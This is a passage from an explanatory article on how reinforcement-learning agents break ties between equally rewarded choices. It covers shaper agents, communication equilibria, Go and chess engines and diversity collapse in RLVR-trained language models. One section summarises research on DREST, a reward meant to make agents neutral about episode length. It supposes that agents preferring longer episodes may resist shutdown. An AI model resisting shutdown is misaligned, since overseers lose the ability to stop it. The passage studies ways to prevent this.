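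To get the models to hunt stag, Garcia Segura and colleagues replaced one learner with a "shaper". The other model still updated its policy after every 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only after its partner had updated five times. The shaper maximised its total reward over that whole period, so it could benefit from actions that taught its partner to cooperate. It also received a running count of past outcomes. In all five runs both models learned to hunt stag, and each earned about 3.96 per round. The payoffs were unchanged, so the improvement came from how the shaper learned.

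A shaper can also exploit its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector earns 4 and its victim 0, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. Raising the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 made it cooperate, but that change is far too large to count as breaking a tie. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its partner 2.86. All these games had only two moves, and the study used a single small model, so larger models that can talk to each other might behave differently.

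### Messages that nobody listens to

Communication can fail because of real ties. Suppose a passenger wants to go to either Starbucks or Peet's, with equal probability, and says one of the two names to a driver who doesn't know which is right. Both earn 1 if the driver goes to the right place and −1 otherwise. If the driver always goes to Starbucks, all messages tie. Both destinations tie for the driver if the passenger always says the same name, because the driver learns nothing from it. These two strategies form an equilibrium with an average reward of 0, since neither agent can gain by changing alone.

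There are also two strict equilibria in which communication works perfectly. In one, the passenger tells the truth and the driver obeys. In the other, the passenger always names the wrong place and the driver always goes to the other one. Both yield a reward of 1, but a driver that had learned the second convention would serve a human passenger badly.

Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, therefore raised the reward to 1.1 when the passenger named the right place and the driver went there. They computed all the equilibria of this game and found seven:

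| Passenger | Driver | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | Always obeys | 1.1 |
| Always lies | Always does the opposite | 1.0 |
| Always says "Starbucks" | Always goes to Starbucks | 0.05 |
| Always says "Peet's" | Always goes to Peet's | 0.05 |
| Nearly always says "Starbucks" | Nearly always goes to Starbucks | 0.048 |
| Nearly always says "Peet's" | Nearly always goes to Peet's | 0.048 |
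| Lies 21 times in 41 | Disobeys 21 times in 41 | 0.024 |

The last equilibrium looks strange, since the passenger lies slightly more often than not and still can't gain by becoming more honest. If the passenger tells the truth with probability x and the driver obeys with probability y, whichever place is involved, the average reward is

4.1xy − 2x − 2y + 1.

When y is 20/41, the terms containing x cancel, so honesty makes no difference to the passenger's reward. By symmetry, obedience makes no difference to the driver's reward when x is 20/41. When both x and y are 20/41, neither agent can gain or lose by changing alone, but both would earn more if the passenger became slightly more honest and the driver slightly more obedient at the same time.

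The same formula helps to explain which convention learning agents adopt. A passenger gains from being more honest when the driver obeys more than 20/41 (48.8%) of the time, and a driver gains from being more obedient when the passenger is honest more often than that. Agents that start by choosing at random are at about 50%, slightly above this threshold, so the small bonus pushes both towards the truthful convention. In 100 runs with a simple policy gradient method, the agents learned the truthful convention 97 times and the reversed one three times. With PPO, the counts were 84 and 16. Random fluctuations early in training could have pushed the agents below the threshold in the runs that ended in the reversed convention.

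A small reward can influence which strict equilibrium agents reach when they start close to the boundary between the two. But even a huge bonus of this kind would leave the reversed convention in place, because a passenger who tells the truth to a driver that does the opposite ends up in the wrong place and receives no bonus. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues instead compute all the equilibria and give both agents the best one. This took less than a second in this game, but it is hard for a conversation with more than two possible messages.

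In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Eccles and colleagues addressed the uninformative equilibria by adding two auxiliary losses, which are extra terms for training to minimise. One encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations, and the other encourages the listener to act differently depending on the message. In the taxi game, the speaking loss would break the tie for a passenger whom the driver ignores, and the listening loss would do the same for a driver who hears nothing useful. Neither loss favours the truthful convention over the reversed one, because both conventions involve informative messages and an attentive listener.

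### Rewarding an even mixture

Most of the methods so far push agents towards one particular choice. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) instead want an agent to keep choosing at random between episodes of different lengths, for safety reasons. An agent that prefers longer episodes may resist being shut down, and one that prefers shorter episodes may misbehave in order to be shut down. They hope that an agent with neither preference would not give up anything to change when shutdown happens.

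Their reward function is called DREST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a series, and the reward for collecting a coin of value c in the i-th game of the series is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current episode length in this series, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the largest coin value the agent could have collected in an episode of that length, gives the best short episode and the best long episode the same main reward. The λ factor then lowers the reward for a length each time the agent repeats it.

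In a series of two games with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coin earns 1 in the first game. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if it repeats the first length and 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054 if it switches. The agent cannot reliably switch, because it cannot tell which game of the series it is playing and so has to use the same policy in both. Always choosing the same length earns 1.949 in total, while choosing each length with probability 0.5 earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of two or more games, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

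DREST rewards variety only in trajectory length. An ordinary entropy bonus would also spread probability over lengths, but it would make the agent's other moves more random too.

In the main test, a game lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues used a simple policy gradient method to train ten agents with DREST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, in series of 64 games. They measured neutrality as the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of game length, so 1 means an even split between short and long games. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

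| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DREST | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and a neutrality of 0.9945 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46. The DREST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others.

The designer of a more realistic task may not know m, and so may be unable to make the lengths exactly equal in value. Thornley and colleagues tested the effect of this by leaving out the division by m and varying the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, although an agent can have a neutrality of 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time.

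The claim that these results carry over to safe shutdown rests on argument, not experiment. In the gridworld, the agent knows exactly how long each choice will make the game, whereas in the real world its actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent willing to choose between lengths at random would be foolish to give up anything to change the odds, and that training will probably remove such foolishness from advanced agents. They describe their more detailed version of the argument as somewhat speculative. DREST also needs an agent that cannot tell the games in a series apart. An agent that could remember earlier games would get more reward by deliberately alternating between lengths, and would then prefer a particular length for the next game.

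Thornley and colleagues conclude that making agents shutdownable this way has only a small downside, since DREST required little extra training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that existing arguments for the seriousness of the problem rely on assumptions that need more support. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. Usefulness compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. Two agents that always collected the best coin for the length they chose would both have a usefulness of 1, even if one always pressed the button and collected an average value of 3 per game, while the other pressed it half the time and collected 2.5.

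## What Go and chess programs do when several moves win

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, tended to give away points when it was winning. As examples, *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) cites moves 210 and 214 of one published game, and many other games that did not end in resignation. An earlier paper, also called *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018), notes that AlphaGo and its successors often won by only a small margin.

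In Go, each player scores a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround at the end. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins. AlphaGo's terminal reward depended only on who won, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by twenty.

Near the end of a game, a move that keeps a 20-point lead and a move that cuts it to 15 may both win for certain, so they tie exactly. Earlier in the game, two such moves nearly tie. Morandin and colleagues model the chance of winning as 1/(1 + exp(−β · lead)), where β rises as the game becomes more settled. With β = 0.5, a player 20 points ahead wins 99.995% of the time and a player 15 points ahead wins 99.94%, so giving up five points lowers the chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points. For a player only 2 points ahead, giving up five points lowers it from 73% to 18%.

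A difference of 0.05 percentage points can easily be smaller than the errors in a neural network's estimates. A real advantage can also outweigh it, since a program rewarded only for winning should give up five points of score if that makes the win even slightly safer. A game record alone doesn't show whether AlphaGo gave up points arbitrarily or to make the win safer.

Because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, neither player is worse off whichever move the program picks from those with exactly equal rewards. The choice does matter to users, since a student who wants to learn the best endgame move gets one that merely wins. Losses tie too, whether by half a point or by fifty. Programs trained only to win therefore play badly in handicap games, where the stronger player starts far behind.

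### KataGo's reward for points

KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds a secondary reward for points. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its purpose as better analysis of human games and better handicap play. If x is the final score difference from the program's point of view, its total utility is

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, normally 19, and c is the weight on points, which Wu set to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. Before each move, the program resets x₀ to the score its network currently expects.

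The arctangent rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so the score term always stays between −c and c. Since winning instead of losing is worth 2, one percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. With c = 0.4 on a full-sized board, extra points have these values:

| Points above the expected score | Score utility | Equivalent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7 percentage points |
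| 5 | 0.066 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.207 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 0.287 | 14.4 |
| No limit | 0.4 | 20 |

Suppose KataGo's expected winning margin is 20 points. A safe move wins by exactly 20 and has a utility of 1. A greedy move usually wins by 25, for a utility of 1.066, but sometimes loses by 10, for a utility of −1.256. If the greedy move loses less than 2.8% of the time, it has the higher average utility, and KataGo would choose it for the five extra points. KataGo's weight on points is far above what the gap bound would allow in such a position, so the score term can outweigh a difference in win probability as well as break ties.

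Resetting x₀ keeps the steep part of the curve near the expected final score. If x₀ stayed at zero, extending a 60-point lead to 65 would be worth only 0.3 percentage points of winning chance instead of 3.3, and KataGo would again be nearly indifferent between moves in its most lopsided games.

The reset also affects how KataGo treats risk. With x₀ fixed at zero, a program 30 points ahead would keep that lead rather than take an even gamble between leads of 20 and 40, because the curve flattens as the lead grows. With x₀ at 30, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so KataGo values the two options equally. It becomes cautious only when the gamble could lose it the game.

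Go programs used small rewards for points before KataGo. Many earlier programs judged a position by playing it out many times with partly random moves. Those that counted wins were stronger than those that averaged points, because an occasional huge win does not make up for many narrow losses. But a program that only counted wins would sometimes give up its lead little by little until it lost. To prevent this, some programs gave 90% of the weight to the result and 10% to an S-shaped function of the point difference, an idea that may have originated with the program Pachi. In KataGo, the score term accounts for up to 0.8 of a total range of 2.8, or about 29%.

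KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, so rewarding points did not prevent strong play. But it is hard to tell how the score term affected KataGo's strength, because Wu introduced many other changes at the same time. He tested several of them by removing one at a time, but he did not test the score term this way. Training took about 1.65 times as long when he removed the parts of the network that predict the final score and who will own each place on the board, but a program can learn to predict points without being rewarded for them.

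AlphaZero's training games often ended in resignation, but KataGo plays its games to the end. Wu argues that the score term still provides a useful learning signal when the winner is no longer in doubt.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares the moves of KataGo, which it calls the strongest open-source Go program, with those of a program that solves certain endgames exactly. In one set of 345 positions, KataGo with a short search always found a move that was optimal against perfect play, but it found the move with the greatest local value only 74% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win. But the moves it chose instead were also optimal. If they led to the same final score, as the usual meaning of "optimal" suggests, then neither part of KataGo's reward favoured the move with the greatest local value.

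### Asking for a bigger win

SAI, a modified version of the open-source program Leela Zero, still uses a reward that depends only on who wins, but its network learns how the chance of winning would change with a different komi. For each position, the network estimates the lead and β, the two numbers in the formula above.

One game result is not enough to estimate two numbers, so SAI's developers restarted some training games from positions where one player was well ahead and changed the komi to make the game even again. This way, the network trained on natural positions with a wide range of komi values.

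When SAI is winning easily, it can evaluate its moves as if it had to win by more. Suppose it is 20 points ahead with β = 0.5, which gives it a 99.995% chance of winning, and it is set to target a chance halfway between that and 50%. For this evaluation, it subtracts 17.8 points from its lead, which lowers the chance to 75%. A move that gives up five points would then lower the chance from 75% to 20%, so SAI avoids it. Without the subtraction, the same move would lower the chance by only 0.05 percentage points.

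At the most extreme setting, SAI treats every position as even and tries to gain every point it can. Morandin and colleagues found that high settings during training hurt its performance, so they mostly trained it with zero or a small value and used higher ones in play. This resembles the older technique of dynamic komi, in which a program changed the komi in its calculations when its estimated chance of winning became too high or too low.

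SAI played five games on a 9×9 board against Oh Chimin, a professional-level player. It estimated that a fair komi on that board would be 7. As White, it won with komi of 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, and lost with 1.5. As Black, it won by 1.5 points despite a komi of 13.5. Morandin and colleagues also report that human reviewers found fewer suboptimal moves in SAI's games than in Leela Zero's. Some of this improvement may not come from the way SAI aims for points, because the two programs also differ in their training games and their networks' inputs.

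### Training on the score alone

A simpler idea is to drop the win-or-loss reward and train the program to maximise its score. Go programmers have long believed that this doesn't work.

A program that maximises its average score can choose a move that will probably lose. Suppose one move always wins by half a point, while another wins by 60 points 10% of the time and loses by 5.5 the other 90%. The average scores are 0.5 and 1.05, so the program chooses the second move and loses nine games in ten. KataGo's utility, with x₀ at 0.5, is 1 for the first move and about −0.84 for the second.

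The second reason is that a single point can change the winner, which might make training unstable. On a 9×9 board, scores run from −81 to 81. If the program rescales them to between −1 and 1, one point becomes only 0.012. A network can have a small average error and still regularly mistake a narrow loss for a narrow win.

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested this belief by training a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board using only the score. A rule that made the program pass whenever passing would win had to be removed, because the program could now gain points by playing on. To replace the previous best version, a new version still had to win at least 55% of 400 games against it, regardless of the margins.

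The program learned to play sensibly, but it stopped improving early. Training ended after 1.4 million games, once 40 rounds in a row had produced no better version. The final version won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3,000 on SAI's scale and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's coauthors. In five of those games, including the one it won, it searched 50 times as many positions per move as in the other ten.

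In several of these games, the program lost from a balanced position because it tried too aggressively to increase its margin. It also tended not to sacrifice a few stones for a better result. One would expect such overreaching from a program with no special incentive to keep the score above zero, and Pasqualini and colleagues cautiously suggest the same explanation.

The experiment shows that training on the score can produce a competent player, contrary to the belief that it doesn't work at all. It also suggests that the score is a worse main reward than winning. Too little training probably doesn't fully explain the weaker result, because SAI's first run on the same board size used about as many games and a smaller network. But there was only one run, and a different way of rescaling the scores might have worked better.

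### Did indifference to dead stones cost KataGo games?

Husna and Müller cite work in which Wang and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. These programs won more than 99% of their games when KataGo used no search, and more than 97% when it used some.

Some early versions of this attack relied on dead stones, which their owner could not save if the opponent chose to capture them. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The strict Tromp–Taylor rules treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a few dead enemy stones can stop a large territory from counting. KataGo passed while such stones were still on the board, the game ended, and it lost.

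This led to an argument online. One side thought that KataGo captured only as many stones as it needed to win comfortably, and that favoring larger wins more strongly would have saved it. The other side replied that KataGo already favors larger wins, and that it left the stones alone because it calculated that capturing them would gain no points.

Wu's paper largely supports the second side. KataGo's training games used a modified version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, in which players don't have to capture stones inside "pass-alive" territory, which is safe even if its owner passes on every turn. Capturing dead stones there changes neither the winner nor the score, so capturing them and leaving them tie on both parts of the reward. A larger c wouldn't break the tie, because it would multiply a difference of zero. Wu also added a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead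 to the same score. This third preference, ranked below winning and points, was harmless under the rules KataGo trained with.

The exception covers only pass-alive territory. Elsewhere, dead stones count in the training games, and a program that leaves them on the board has misjudged the position. A stronger preference for points would not obviously fix this. In the games KataGo lost, capturing the stones would have won it the game, so the main reward was already enough to favor capturing them, but KataGo passed because it wrongly evaluated the position as won.

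The first side's evidence was a practice game in which KataGo left dead stones on the board, but both explanations predict this behaviour. Varying c and the rules one at a time could distinguish them. Neither explains the later attacks, which beat KataGo by capturing a large ring-shaped group of its stones.

### Shuffling in won chess endings

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a chess program that volunteers developed from Leela Zero. It learns from wins, draws and losses, so a quick checkmate and a slow one earn the same reward. In won endings it became known for moving its pieces back and forth without making progress.

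In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that Lc0 reached winning endings like a grandmaster and then took as long as possible to win them. Lc0 was using endgame tables, which list the result of every position with few pieces, so it could look up which moves won. But those moves all had exactly the same value, so looking them up did not help it choose a faster win.

The tie eventually ends because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Near that limit, another aimless move would turn the win into a draw, so it no longer ties with a useful one. A reply in the thread said that Lc0 shuffled its pieces until the limit was near.

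Some developers regarded this as a matter of taste. A user called 123 asked for suggestions in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), and Dietrich Kappe replied that the results were already quite good but the aesthetics were not. Kappe suggested switching to a conventional chess program late in the game, adding a small bonus for pleasing moves such as pawn advances, or using a new feature called the moves-left head.

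Version 0.25 of Lc0, in May 2020, added a network output, or "head", that predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0, 2020). The developers hoped that it would make the search take shorter routes to a win, and that using it in training games would teach later networks not to shuffle pieces aimlessly even when the head was not in use.

The search scores each move on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. The moves-left head adds a bonus for moves that shorten a win or prolong a loss. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the program multiplies the predicted change in length by a number called the slope, and limits the result to 0.03. It then multiplies that result by 1.65|Q| − 0.65Q², where Q is the score of the position before the move. This factor is 1 when the win or loss is certain. The bonus applies only when Q is above 0.8 or below −0.8.

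For a tournament in 2023, Lc0 used a slope of 0.0027. In a completely won position, a move that shortened the game by 5 moves would then earn a bonus of about 0.014. One that shortened it by 20 would earn 0.054 without the limit, but gets 0.03. Since the scale from loss to win is 2 wide, this is worth 1.5 percentage points of winning chance. (The list of default settings shows a slope of 0.00, which would turn the feature off, but it gives only two decimal places.)

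The developers took a while to settle on these values. In April 2020, *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* (Pfannschmidt, 2020) recommended a limit of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 to anyone who wanted to see the feature in action. With those values, a faster win could in principle outweigh a large loss of winning chance. A test release of version 0.26 had a default threshold of 1.0, so the bonus never applied unless the user changed the threshold. By version 0.30, the default had fallen to 0, and the developers raised it to 0.8 and made the bonus increase gradually above that point.

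The best test of its effect on strength used the same network with and without the bonus. Moisan-Plante, in *Lc0 26.2 10x128 nets vs Stockfish 12*, ran 1,000 games with each version against Stockfish, another leading chess program, in September 2020:

| Version | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating relative to Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the moves-left bonus | 100 | 694 | 206 | −37.3 ± 12.1 |
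| Without it | 94 | 703 | 203 | −38.4 ± 11.5 |

The difference is far smaller than the margin of error. This comparison is cleaner than any of those between Go programs because only one thing changed. But the test stopped games early once one side had a decisive advantage or few pieces remained, which are the positions in which Lc0 used to shuffle. The result suggests that the bonus does little harm earlier in the game, but provides almost no evidence about whether it helps to finish a won one.

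The evidence that the feature shortens games is informal. Richardson (2021), in *Lc0 Game Length*, wrote that it did not seem to make Lc0 stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. That is plausible, but it is one user's impression, and Lc0's networks were changing at the same time.

The moves-left head is still part of Lc0, and release 0.32.1 fixed an error in how one version of the software calculated it. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), which reposts an update from the team, reports interruptions to training since January, after a storage server went offline. The team was considering adding more heads to the network.

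Endgame tables can show how often Lc0 throws away a win. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested it on every nontrivial position with three or four pieces. With a strong network and a search of 400 simulations per move, Lc0 made no mistakes with three pieces. In endings with a queen against a rook, it made 46 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions.

These findings support Kappe's view that Lc0's results were good. But Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, so a program that shuffled for 40 moves before winning would get a perfect score. They did not establish how often Lc0 keeps a win but moves further from checkmate, or how often this would lead to a draw under the 50-move rule.

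Lc0 can also use the tables to break ties in the positions they cover. An optional setting, off by default, restricts it to the winning moves that lead most quickly to a capture or a pawn move, either of which resets the 50-move count. This is a true lexicographic order, because the tables contain exact results and the program needs no weight or tolerance. However, the fastest route to the next capture or pawn move isn't always the fastest route to checkmate.

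## Language models trained on correct answers

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat each token as an action and the question plus the text so far as the state. In the simplest setup, the model earns a reward only at the last token, for the whole response.

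In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier sets the reward. It may compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. A response that passes earns 1 and any other response earns 0, so all correct responses to a question tie. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which responses people prefer. Two responses rarely tie under that method because the second model's scores can take any value.

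### One update, step by step

Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe how it works. For each question, the model writes a group of K responses and the verifier scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the program makes several updates from one group of responses, it also limits how far moving each response's probability can improve the training objective.

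Suppose a question has two correct approaches, A and B. The model uses each 30% of the time and a wrong approach 40% of the time. In a group of eight responses, four happen to use A, one uses B and three are wrong. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.29. The advantages sum to 3.10 for A, 0.77 for B and −3.87 for the wrong approach. If each approach has its own logit, as in the toy game, and the learning rate is 0.1, then after the update the model uses A 40.7% of the time, B 32.3% and the wrong approach 27.0%.

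Both correct approaches became more likely, but A's probability rose more than four times as much as B's, only because A came up more often in one small sample. A is also likely to come up more often in the next group, which should contain 3.3 responses with A and 2.6 with B on average.

If all eight responses are correct, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all eight are wrong.

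### How a lucky lead grows

Lochab and colleagues prove that any policy that gives only correct responses maximises the RLVR objective, however it divides its probability among them. This is the toy game's line of optimal policies again. They then calculate what sampling does to that division. For two correct approaches with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ changes at each update by an average of

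η · K · A⁺ · (p₁ − p₂),

where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response. Whichever approach is ahead therefore tends to pull further ahead. An approach that has become rare also gets few chances to recover. With a probability of 1%, it appears in fewer than 8% of groups of eight, and whenever it is missing, the approaches that did appear gain on it.

They tested this with a policy small enough to observe completely. It chose among 20 tokens, three of which were correct, and trained with GRPO for 300 steps. There were five runs from each of three starting points:

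| Starting ratio of the three correct tokens | Which token came to dominate |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The early leader, in all five runs |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The early leader, in all five runs |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first token three times, each of the others once |

By the end, the entropy among the correct tokens had fallen to about 16% of its maximum when training began from the first starting point, and to about 32% when it began from the second. These are roughly the entropies of a 96 to 4 split and an 89 to 11 split between two tokens. The policy still gave correct tokens nearly all the time, so someone who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the drop.

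Lochab and colleagues describe the collapse as accelerating because the gap p₁ − p₂ widens, but they treat A⁺ as fixed, and it shrinks as the model improves. If a share P of a large group is correct, A⁺ is √((1 − P)/P), which is 1.73 at 25% accuracy, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. For a given split between the two approaches, the drift is proportional to √(P(1 − P)), so it is fastest when the model gets the question right half the time. At 99% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong response and so have no effect. A model should therefore lose most of its variety on a question while it is still learning to answer it.

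### Is the objective to blame?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive nearly the same equation but draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse onto one outcome inevitable, even with equal rewards and perfect exploration, and that preventing it requires a different objective.

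Their equation is correct for a policy with one logit per outcome, but it depends on the learning rule as well as the objective. Natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward but keeps the ratio between the winning moves constant in the one-move toy game. Lochab and colleagues more carefully attribute the collapse to both an objective that doesn't distinguish between correct responses and the way training samples responses.

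Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent to cross a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards. There are 35 routes to one goal and 7 to the other, so the first is easier to reach by chance. The agent found both goals early in training, but under GRPO it ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach the opposite conclusion from Lochab and colleagues about GRPO's average update. In their model, this update multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, so the ratios between them change only through sampling noise. The two theories disagree because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar measure a step using the geometry of natural policy gradient, while Lochab and colleagues use that of ordinary softmax policy gradient.

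The two accounts predict different winners. If noise alone drove a policy to a single answer, each answer's probability of winning would equal its starting share. The early leader would then win all ten of the uneven runs in the table only about once in 1,500 tries, though this comparison is rough because the runs stopped short of complete collapse. The result favours a systematic drift, but the experiment gave each token its own logit, the assumption that produces the drift. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, and neither account predicts exactly what happens.

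### The base model's preferences

Another explanation starts with the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse training with a penalty for moving away from the base model. They identify two biases towards correct responses that were already more likely under the base model. Training is more likely to sample these responses, and therefore to reward them, and it also raises their probability by more percentage points.

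The proportions among correct responses change only because training finds some of them more often than others. Suppose the base model gives one correct response 8% of the time, another 2%, and a wrong response otherwise. If training rewards both and eliminates the errors, they end at 80% and 20%, still a ratio of 4 to 1. This result is the information projection of the base model onto the policies that give only correct responses. In a sample of 16 responses, however, the first appears at least once 74% of the time and the second only 28%. A correct response that never appears earns no reward and loses probability along with the wrong ones.

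Gai and colleagues correct for this with a secondary reward. They subtract γ times the logarithm of each correct response's probability under the base model from its reward, so rarer correct responses earn more. If the penalty for departing from the base model has weight β and training finds every correct response, γ = β/2 reduces the 4-to-1 ratio to 2 to 1, and γ = β reduces it to 1 to 1.

Applying the bonus only to correct responses matters. Giving the same bonus to all responses improved results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but did worse than plain GRPO on the maths benchmark MATH500. Penalising entropy had the reverse effect. The proposed explanation is that Countdown problems have many correct solutions, so the gain in variety outweighs the extra errors.

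Losing variety among correct responses to one question can also reduce accuracy on others, even though those correct responses earn equal rewards. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the different final answers that models gave to questions they had not yet solved. With the same number of samples, the models in training gave fewer different answers than the base model, and they eventually solved fewer of the training questions. A group of responses with no correct answer produces no update, so the drop in variety on unsolved questions must have come from training on other questions.

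### Counting different correct answers

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced *ModeBench*, a benchmark of tasks where a program can decide whether two solutions are different, which is hard to judge for essays or proofs. In graph colouring, for example, the model must colour a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. The verifier checks the colouring and identifies which valid colouring it is. Two responses with the same colouring count as the same solution, even if their wording differs.

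The benchmark measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses to a question give different solutions. If qᵢ is the share of correct responses that give solution i, this is

1 − (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …).

A model that gives three solutions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time scores 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. An even split would score 0.67, and always giving the same solution would score 0. Wrong responses don't enter the calculation, so a model cannot raise its score just by being right more often.

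D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three RLVR algorithms on each of five kinds of task. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On programming tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the algorithm. The comparisons are not independent, since they all start from the same model, but the same pattern appeared in models of other sizes.

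Much stronger models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 difficult graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 colourings were correct, but the model averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Two correct responses to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, giving a diversity score of 0.049. Asking more often added little variety. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 responses produced between one and four different solutions.

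These results suggest that the choice of solution is partly arbitrary. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settle on different solutions, so combining two models' responses covers more solutions than using either alone. The results don't show that RLVR made GPT-5.6 Sol repetitive, because there was no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

### Aiming for an even split

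Lochab and colleagues propose that a model should give all correct responses with equal probability and never give a wrong one. They call this the uniform-correct policy. One argument for it is that it is robust when a correct response stops working. If a question has four correct responses and one stops working, the uniform-correct policy still succeeds 75% of the time, whichever response fails. A policy that splits its probability 70–10–10–10 succeeds only 30% of the time if its most likely response fails.

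They also claim that this policy is exactly optimal under an ordinary entropy bonus if the bonus is small enough. But as in the toy game, the optimum keeps a little probability on wrong responses at any positive weight τ, and it approaches the uniform-correct policy only as τ goes to zero. The proof assumes that moving a small probability ε from wrong responses to correct ones changes the entropy by at most a constant times ε. The change can be about ε · ln(1/ε), which exceeds any such bound when ε is small enough.

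With 3 correct tokens and 17 wrong ones, the difference hardly matters, because τ = 0.1 leaves only 0.026% of the probability on the wrong tokens. But a language model can write far more wrong responses than correct ones. If there were a trillion wrong responses for every correct one, τ would have to be below about 0.036 for the model to be more likely to answer correctly than incorrectly.

Their own method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), avoids this problem. It maximises

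log Z − τ · KL(u, q),

where Z is the total probability of a correct response, q is how the model divides that probability among correct responses, u is an even division and KL is the relative entropy. A policy can maximise both terms at once, so the uniform-correct policy is the only optimum for every positive τ.

UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct responses in a group and shifts some of it towards the less likely ones. If a group contains two correct responses, one four times as likely as the other, then with τ = 0.2 the likelier one gets 0.88 times its usual advantage and the other 1.12 times. Two features of this rule may limit its effect. When every response in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so there is nothing to redistribute. The formula also uses the probability of the whole response, and for long responses these probabilities can differ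 by many orders of magnitude. Unless the program rescales them, nearly all the shifted advantage then goes to the single least likely response, which may just be oddly worded.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves with one response, and Pass@64 the percentage it solves at least once in 64 responses:

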